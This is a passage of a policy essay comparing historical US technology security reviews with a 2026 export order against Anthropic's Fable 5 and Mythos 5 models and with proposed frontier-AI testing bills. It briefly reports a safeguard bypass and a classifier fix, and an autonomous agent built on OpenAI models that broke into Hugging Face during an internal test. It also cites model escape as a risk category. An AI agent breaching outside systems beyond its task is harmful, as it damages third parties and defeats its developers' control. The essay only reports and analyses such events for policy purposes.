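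A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees. American customers could still lawfully use both models. But the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The encryption controls of the 1990s also affected Americans, because companies sold them the weaker products built for export, but that happened over years.

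Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on June 15, and the two sides then held daily talks. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

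The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use Fable 5, which had more. The arrangement makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than any safeguard.

On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. S&P Global (2026) later described the reversal as partial, but *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Lutnick's letter as ending the licence requirement for both. S&P Global's description may reflect Anthropic's statement that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners should get Mythos 5. Through that coordination, officials kept some influence over who received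 the model after giving up the legal power to block customers.

### How a prompt became an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), is an export rule that lets BIS, the department's export-control bureau, tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific export because there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence service in China, Russia or certain other countries will use the item.

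The government chose the is-informed letter partly because it takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied worldwide, so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian accountant as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on military-intelligence grounds, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern. Officials could argue that a narrower order would have failed, because a Chinese officer can open an account under a Canadian name. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*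 notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The government also had to identify a controlled item. Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not say what other item Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed for. According to Mayer Brown, if he meant that each model was itself the controlled technology, the department was taking that position for the first time.

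Finally, the government had to show that there was an export. For a customer in Paris, that meant showing that something controlled had left the country. For the French student in Boston, it meant relying on the deemed-export rule, which covers only a "release" of technology or source code. Both arguments depend on what the customer receives. A customer types a prompt, Anthropic runs the model on its own or a cloud provider's computers, and the customer gets back an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

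The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously concluded, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that technology is released only if it is revealed to a person, and that theoretical access is not enough.

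In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that the department did not already have this power. The bill is only modest evidence of that, and weaker than the department's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt and one chamber's vote does not settle what a 2018 statute means.

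The government's best reply may be distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of what a model can do, giving it access starts to resemble transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to compiled software. An expert can laboriously work backwards from a compiled program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs. The comparison favours Anthropic, but a rule written for ordinary software may not fully account for how much a rival can learn by questioning a model on a large scale.

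### Answers as controlled technology

The government could instead have argued that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* sets out this case. Export rules define controlled information by its content, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. A usable design for a missile guidance system is just as sensitive when it comes from a chatbot.

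The essay describes tests that the Law Reform Institute ran on models from four leading American developers. The testers asked straightforward questions about several categories of weapon on the munitions list, without trying to bypass safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the results show that the legal problem exists but not how much the answers would help a weapons maker.

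On this view, the exporter is the company that runs the model and decides who can use it. The company could be liable even if a user had tricked the model, because civil penalties for export violations do not depend on intent. It also could not always defend itself on the grounds that the model was trained on public material, because a model can combine published facts into guidance that nobody has published, and it gives each answer to one person rather than to the public.

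Rozenshtein thinks the argument could cover answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. It avoids the dispute over release, since the user clearly receives the answer, but it supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. A foreign customer who asks Fable 5 to correct the grammar in a letter receives nothing that export law controls. To justify blocking that customer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, and the two sides disagreed about that. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but no particular outputs.

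The argument would also be hard to apply generally. Experts can take hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled, and the result can depend on the recipient's nationality. A developer cannot do this for every answer its model gives. The *Just Security* essay therefore recommends that agencies concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and consider whether foreign models can produce the same information.

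Model weights fit export law better than access or answers do, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But ordinary customers never get the weights, so a control limited to them would mostly have affected foreign employees at Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that these employees included some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The government's legal case was therefore weaker for the millions of customers who lost access than for a few employees.

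### What the government obtained

The order worked as a compelled review because, in practice, Anthropic could not restore either model to its users until it satisfied the Commerce Department. Lutnick later wrote that his department worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Less than a month earlier, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, whose testing provisions disclaim any authority to require preclearance.

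The most concrete result was a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's responses. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that applied to the old safeguards too, it is hard to see what justified a worldwide ban. Officials may have thought, however, that even a small gap was unacceptable for a model so good at hacking.

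According to Lutnick's June 30 letter, Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. The last promise is the broadest, because it applies to models the order never covered, but it is vague. The published extracts do not define the protocols, give officials a right to stop a release, or name a penalty if Anthropic fails to cooperate.

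Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised to give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with them. It will also tell officials about significant bypasses of the safeguards, let them test the fixes, and provide computing power for government research. It promised to help develop a voluntary industry standard as well. Anthropic had already been sharing models with government testers for nearly two years and acknowledged that the list included existing work, so not everything on it resulted from the order.

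Anthropic's competitor OpenAI also made concessions. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had delayed the full public launch at the government's request. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but said he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

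Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, write that the administration extended its restrictions to GPT-5.6. The other accounts describe a request, and no published letter required OpenAI to get a licence. OpenAI had good reason to agree, because its main rival had just lost its best models for two weeks. It also wanted a say in how the government would handle later releases, so fear of a similar letter may not have been its only motive.

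### Objections in Congress and in court

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed it publicly. In its June 12 statement, the company said Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. It argued that nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process, based on technical facts, for blocking unsafe models.

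The company had commercial reasons to settle. It had recently filed confidentially to go public, having last been valued at more than $900 billion, and a long legal fight would have kept its newest products off the market.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Their letter, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), contained twelve questions. The members asked for the technical evidence and the names of the bodies that had evaluated it. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and what the company would have to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by June 26. The government withdrew the order on June 30 without publishing the criteria it had used.

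David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in the administration's defense that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model before the order, and that the company had refused. If so, the order was not a complete surprise. But an informal request is a poor substitute for a hearing, where the company could have seen the evidence in writing and answered it before losing its customers.

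Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. According to S&P Global, he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI was the part of the Commerce Department responsible for such assessments. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to formally approve an is-informed letter.

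Kessler's explanation fits the military-intelligence rule better than the other power Lutnick had cited. The House members had asked whether the department followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817(b)(2) sets out for identifying emerging technologies and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. Kessler's general point about is-informed letters does not answer that question. The two sides resolved the dispute by changing and then withdrawing the requirement, and neither of Lutnick's later letters granted a licence. The ordinary licensing procedure, in which other departments have a formal role, therefore seems to have played little part.

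The administration also cited its speed in its defence. After the second letter, a Commerce Department spokesman said officials had needed just two weeks to protect security while keeping America's lead in AI. The whole episode took less than half of the 45 days CFIUS has for its first review of an investment. But CFIUS usually reviews a deal before it closes, while this review took place after customers had begun to depend on the product.

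Kessler said he expected the government to make more rules for frontier releases and pointed to the June executive order as the current framework. When Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer can still legally decline the executive order's voluntary tests, but it has to consider that officials could respond with a letter that stops its foreign sales the same day.

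Members of both parties raised concerns. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

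Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued over the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company used Fable 5 to build and operate its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allowed, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

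Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has barred the president from restricting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Lutnick had relied on the 2018 statute instead, so this argument would have mattered most if the government had turned to the emergency powers act. Legion's argument about the meaning of "release" challenged the order more directly.

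No court ruled on either argument. Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). As in Bernstein's case, the government relaxed its controls before the courts settled whether they were lawful. BIS can therefore still claim that remote use of a model is an export, and companies can still cite the agency's old opinions to dispute that claim.

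Anthropic won a separate case in August 2026 over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it the notice that due process requires, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. She noted that officials were discussing collaboration on Mythos and thought this was inconsistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software. Her ruling concerned the government's actions as a buyer and did not decide whether the export order was legal.

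### Foreign customers and later controls

The order may have reduced foreign trust in American companies. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, argues that foreign users now have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and less advanced alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a freely downloadable model the day after the order and advertised its borderless access. They see the release as a response to American policy, but a laboratory cannot train a competitive model overnight, so the order probably influenced the marketing more than the model itself.

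They also overstate the effect on the laboratories' staff. They cite figures showing that up to 70 per cent of technical employees at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the engineers. But the order did not apply to citizens or permanent residents, wherever they were born. It still excluded some of Anthropic's employees from Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the second letter exempted them, and from Fable 5 until the government withdrew the controls on June 30.

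No second export order against an AI model had become public by early December 2026. Because is-informed letters are confidential, unlike published regulations, another could have been issued without the public knowing. The June letter became known at once because hundreds of millions of people could no longer use a product. A letter restricting an unreleased model might attract no attention.

In November, BIS published an interim rule on another kind of remote access. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the rule controls the chips before they reach the data centre, the bureau did not have to claim that using a computer remotely is itself an export. The restrictions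 took effect immediately, though the bureau invited comments for 60 days.

The November rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The rescission removed the export-control category for the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Yet weights fit the ordinary idea of an export much better than a customer's prompt does. BIS can still send a developer an is-informed letter, but developers have no published technical threshold for predicting when one will come.

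## What the regimes have in common and where they differ

The table lists answers to the six questions for secrecy orders, the two periods of encryption review, CFIUS mitigation agreements and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

| | Secrecy orders | Encryption review before 2000 | License Exception ENC | CFIUS agreements | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any patent application for an invention made in the United States | A plan to export | A plan to export, under published technical criteria | A foreign investment | Officials' judgement about two named models |
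| Government's hold | The patent, then prison for breaking an order | Foreign sales | Foreign sales without an individual licence | The deal, even after it closes | Foreign customers and staff; in practice, all customers |
| What the firm hands over | A full written description | Specifications, test output and sometimes source code | Technical details of sensitive products; little or nothing for most others | Details of the deal, then access to sites, records and staff | Safeguards for CAISI to test |
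| Time limit and default rule | Orders renewable every year without limit | None under the munitions list, short targets after 1996; blocked until approved | 30 days for sensitive products, then released | 105 to 120 days, restarted by refiling; no safe harbour without a decision | None; blocked until officials withdrew the order |
| Conditions and who checks | Limits on disclosure; the inventor reports earlier disclosures | Short keys, later key-recovery plans; officials reviewed progress every six months | Sales reports on some products, which go to BIS and Fort Meade | Rules on data, staff and suppliers; agencies check, helped by monitors the company pays | A new classifier, which CAISI tested, and promises about future models |
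| Appeal or compensation | Petition to the agency behind the order, then the Commerce Secretary; a right to claim compensation | No independent appeal against a refusal | The firm can apply for an individual licence | A right to see unclassified evidence; no court review of the president's security judgement | No hearing beforehand and no court ruling afterwards |

### What the owner could give up

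In the three older regimes, the government attached its demands to a patent, foreign customers or a foreign investor's money, and an owner willing to do without these could usually avoid review. None of the three required an American firm to pass a security test before selling its own product at home. Companies that made encryption software only for Americans did have to register with the State Department, the National Research Council noted in 1996, but registration did not give officials a right to test the software.

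There were partial exceptions. The secrecy order on Carl Nicolai's scrambler stopped him from selling it to Americans, though officials had that power only because he had applied for a patent. TikTok's draft agreement would have required Oracle to inspect each update before it reached American phones. That is very close to pre-release testing, but TikTok had a foreign owner and the government never signed the agreement.

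Export review also weakened the encryption many Americans used. In the mid-1990s Netscape sold a boxed web browser with strong encryption in the United States. Foreigners could download the online version, so the company limited that version's encryption to a strength it could export. The council found that far more Americans used the online version than the boxed one because it was easier to get.

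The June 2026 order fits this pattern worst. Anthropic could not comply simply by giving up foreign sales, because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. A software company in the 1990s could choose to sell only in American shops, but an AI company with millions of online users would first have to check everyone's nationality. Until it can do that, an export order can keep its product off the American market as effectively as a domestic ban.

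### Who managed to resist

The government relaxed the encryption controls after software companies, academics and privacy groups campaigned against them and foreign competitors began to win sales. Private inventors under secrecy orders have had no such coalition. They are few, and the orders make it hard for them to find one another.

George Davida is an exception, because the government lifted his secrecy order within weeks although he had no large coalition behind him. Publicity can evidently substitute for a coalition, but few inventors have attracted it.

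Financial dependence on the government may matter as much as allies do. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, ask why technology companies put up with broad export controls during the Cold War. They point out that the federal government paid for 65 per cent of American research and development in 1960, and that NASA and the Defense Department were the only buyers of semiconductors in the first four years of production. By 2024 the federal share of research spending had fallen to 19 per cent, and federal purchases now make up less than 1 per cent of sales at companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet.

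This helps explain why most secrecy orders cause no dispute, since they fall on work the government paid for. It explains less well why the cryptographers of the 1970s resisted, since Davida, Leonard Adleman and the researchers at MIT all relied on federal grants. But a professor who loses a grant still has a job, while a contractor may not survive losing its main customer.

In June 2026, Anthropic had money and a huge number of users, but its main rival, OpenAI, cooperated with the government instead of joining Anthropic in opposing it. Anthropic regained its customers, but the government did not concede the legal point.

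### Which reviews lasted

The encryption review that survived after 2000 is much narrower, faster and easier to predict than the system it replaced. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the old 40-bit limit, which it thought was probably a political compromise. Nearly every industry representative who spoke to the council complained that the process was unpredictable. One company had waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be a formality.

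Secrecy orders have lasted in peacetime for more than 70 years, although the government hides most of its criteria and can renew an order indefinitely. A review therefore doesn't have to be narrow, timed and predictable to last.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) also lasted a long time, from 1949 to 1994, without staying narrow. It was an informal arrangement, with no treaty behind it, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, found that American officials repeatedly tried to widen the controls. In the 1970s they shifted their focus from finished products to the know-how for making them, which is much harder to divide into civilian and military kinds. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan they pressed their allies to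 restrict even ordinary personal computers.

Few people could challenge either regime. The National Academies described the American rules behind the Cold War controls as "virtually immune from judicial review". Encryption was different because millions of ordinary customers came to want it, and companies could show Congress the sales they were losing. A technology with a large commercial market therefore probably needs a narrow and predictable review, but a secretive review can last for decades if it mostly affects government contractors.

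### Delay as a bargaining tool

Official deadlines can make a review look faster than it is, because much of the bargaining happens before the formal review begins. In the 1990s the NSA counted from the formal application and usually answered within a few weeks. According to the National Research Council, it could do this because it had already discussed the product with the company and settled what had to change. Companies counted those discussions as part of the delay. The NSA was willing to meet them early in the design and sign nondisclosure agreements, but it would not promise a licence for a product that did not yet exist. Investors have a similar experience with CFIUS, since they usually submit a draft notice before the committee accepts the formal one.

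While firms waited, officials could ask for things that Congress had never specified. No statute required 40-bit keys or key-recovery plans. The State Department published the detailed terms for quick approval of 40-bit software in a newsletter, so it could change them without inviting public comment. The CFIUS statute allows conditions that address a security risk, but does not mention letting the president veto a steel company's headquarters move. Anthropic's promises included future models that the June order did not cover.

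Some of this flexibility is useful. Congress could not list in advance every safeguard a foreign investment might need, and CFIUS at least has to base its conditions on a risk analysis. But a firm that needs an answer this month cannot wait two years for a court to decide whether a condition is lawful.

Secrecy orders fit this pattern worst. The defence agencies can hold up a patent for decades, but they have little to bargain over because they want the invention kept secret, not redesigned. Under License Exception ENC, the agencies have less chance to bargain because the exporter can normally go ahead if they don't respond.

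### Did the controls buy time?

Critics of the June order often cited encryption as proof that software controls fail because software spreads anyway. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argued that controls on digital goods have historically fared far worse than controls on physical ones. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* adds that the Clinton administration moved encryption controls to the Commerce Department in 1996 once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics. This account overstates the retreat. In the order that began the transfer, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) named key recovery as something the new controls could promote, and officials kept limiting key lengths for three more years.

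Publishing a cipher also does not put it into products that people use. The National Research Council concluded that the export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign firms built encryption into ordinary programs. The council also read the brochures and manuals of foreign security products and found elementary mistakes, such as a British product that allowed a one-character key. But it had no reason to think American security products were better on average, and it accepted that major powers made their own ciphers, which the controls could not affect.

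The argument that controls buy time rests mainly on CoCom. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but they later allow that its results may have been mixed, and they give no figure for the time it gained. Lind and Mastanduno cite a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. That figure covers the whole lead, not just the part the controls produced, and Mountain had an obvious interest in finding that his programme worked.

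A later estimate has the same problem. According to Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, the CIA put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind in 1986 but judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor. The CIA blamed poor Soviet production and management more.

The Soviet Union often made poor use of the Western technology it obtained. A 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied designs by hand with tracing paper, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. An economy this inefficient would have lagged even without controls, so CoCom is weak evidence of how controls would affect a more capable rival.

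Some of the denied goods did matter. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with restricted machine tools that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. Merton values the sale at $17 million and doubts the $30 billion estimate of the damage, which was based mostly on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. But NATO found the submarines harder to track, so blocking the sale would have been worthwhile even if the true damage was far smaller.

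The two readings are easier to reconcile than they look because they concern different goods. A factory that smuggles in a machine tool has only that one, and needs spare parts and expert help to run it, while someone who smuggles out a program can copy it a million times. CoCom also had the cooperation of the main suppliers, which a National Academies panel considered essential to denying or significantly delaying access to strategic technology. Washington had much less foreign help in controlling encryption, and it imposed the June 2026 order alone.

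An AI model that runs on its developer's servers does not fit neatly into either type of good. Customers never receive a copy they could post online, so the developer can cut them off, which Netscape could not do. But customers can disguise who they are or train a rival model on the answers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of three Chinese companies on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties. This was legal because the restrictions on the parent companies did not extend to subsidiaries buying AI services. Bloomfield and Gordon put recent Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, so even a successful control on access might not gain much time.

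### What evidence would settle it

For the Cold War, researchers could compare how far the Soviet Union lagged in controlled technologies with how far it lagged in equally difficult ones that it was free to buy. If the gaps were similar, the Soviet economy would explain the lag better than CoCom's controls. Merton reports that analysts blamed the Soviet gap in most sectors on slow adoption of new technology, which suggests the economy was the main cause. But CoCom's members chose to control the technologies they thought most important, so fair comparisons would be hard to find.

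Americans could buy strong American encryption products that the export controls kept from foreigners. The National Research Council noted that few people used encryption in the United States or abroad, which suggests that lack of interest explains some of what the NSA's supporters attributed to the controls. The comparison is imperfect because the controls had also weakened the products that Americans bought.

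Better evidence would be the share of foreign messages the NSA could read each year before and after the government relaxed the controls in January 2000, but any such record would be highly classified. The government has also withheld less sensitive evidence. Clinton's 1996 order kept even facts about foreign encryption products from the public, although private researchers were already counting those products using product brochures. A good test of what a secrecy order achieved would be whether another country developed the same invention a year later. Outsiders cannot check this because the inventions are secret.

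Opening the archives might still not settle the question. In 1987, a National Academies panel reviewed intelligence on Soviet technology and found that it often arrived too late to show the effect of recent changes in the controls. Merton quotes a CIA economist who admitted that the agency had struggled to evaluate illicit technology transfers despite an "enormous appetite" in Washington for the answer.

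The June 2026 order is even harder to judge because accounts differ on what officials feared. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the government acted after another company reported bypassing the safeguards. A later report, based on a single source, said officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern. If the bypass was the main danger, testers can measure how well the new classifier works. If officials feared copying, testers would need evidence of what the group had extracted before June 12, and none is public.

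## Which features fit the testing of frontier AI models

The bill closest to the older security reviews is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in the House on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or possibly 60, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

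In September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) led negotiations on a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would legally require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic harm, and would let the government block models it judged unsafe. A developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. In mid-September the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests, and they had published no text.

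Anthropic wrote its own draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model under the draft, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The department would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these limits after the June export order.

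Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers. The commerce secretary could also issue an emergency order against a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Other proposals would put testing under NIST or, in a Senate bill, the Energy Department. A House Science Committee text (2026) would keep the agreements voluntary.

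The idea of compulsory review predates the Mythos model. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department with the power to prohibit a model after a 90-day review. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

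The 2026 bills face the same deadline, because any that do not pass by January 3, 2027 must start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. Thune will therefore lose his post as majority leader, and Gottheimer and Trahan will be in the majority. By December Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. If President Trump vetoes a testing law, the Democrats will need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

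### What should start a review

The FRONTIER Act and the 2024 bill both start from the amount of computation used in training, and cover a model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A developer can count its own operations, much as an exporter can look up the key length at which encryption rules apply, so it knows whether the rules will cover a model before building it. Anthropic had no such warning before the June order.

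The computation used to train a model is a better measure of its cost than of its capabilities. If training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below a computing threshold. The 2024 bill would have required the commerce secretary to send Congress recommended changes at least every two years. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, and a change could not take effect until 180 days after publication. Executive Order 14409 measures models by their capabilities instead, but its criteria are secret. A compromise could follow CFIUS, which uses short declarations to separate simple deals from difficult ones. A public computing threshold could determine who must notify the government, and a quick test of capabilities could determine which models need a full review.

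Some proposals also exempt smaller companies. The licensed assessments in the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold almost nothing would be exempt. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, the basis of its draft, would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. The framework's test is better for a laboratory that keeps its most capable models to itself, because research spending alone can meet the financial threshold.

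### Models in use before release

A review that begins with release has the same weakness as the Invention Secrecy Act, under which the government reviews an invention only if the inventor files for a patent. The weakness is greater for AI because a developer can use a model long before selling it. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal OpenAI test that used an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). NSA review before release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

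Even the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, might not cover a repeat. The bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Homeland Security Department order a system slowed or shut down, but only for systems that companies offer to others, and only after incidents outside structured testing. The 2024 bill likewise defined deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act goes further: large developers would have to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally, and the commerce secretary's emergency orders could cover internal use.

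Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different starting point on November 30. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news story, reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself. None of the older regimes offers a precedent, because none restricted what an ordinary American firm did internally with its own invention. The secrecy order comes closest, but it begins with a patent filing.

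### Models that change after release

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer would need a new review before deploying a model that it had substantially modified. When this requirement applies would depend on how "substantially" is defined. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or a new way for customers to train it further, if the change "necessitates" a fresh assessment. This definition is nearly circular, and the bill leaves the Commerce Department to write proper criteria.

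A developer that makes one substantial change a month would almost always have a review in progress if reviews took 30 days, and would usually have two if they took 60. The encryption rules avoid repeated reviews by letting a company lengthen the keys in a product it has already classified and just send notice. But a longer key has a predictable effect, while a new tool or another round of training can give a model abilities that nobody expected.

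TikTok's draft agreement, which let Oracle inspect server changes after they went live, is more useful here. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can reverse a change by restoring the previous version. It therefore seems reasonable to test smaller changes after release, if testers learn of each change at once and can have it reversed.

### What testers need, and who they should be

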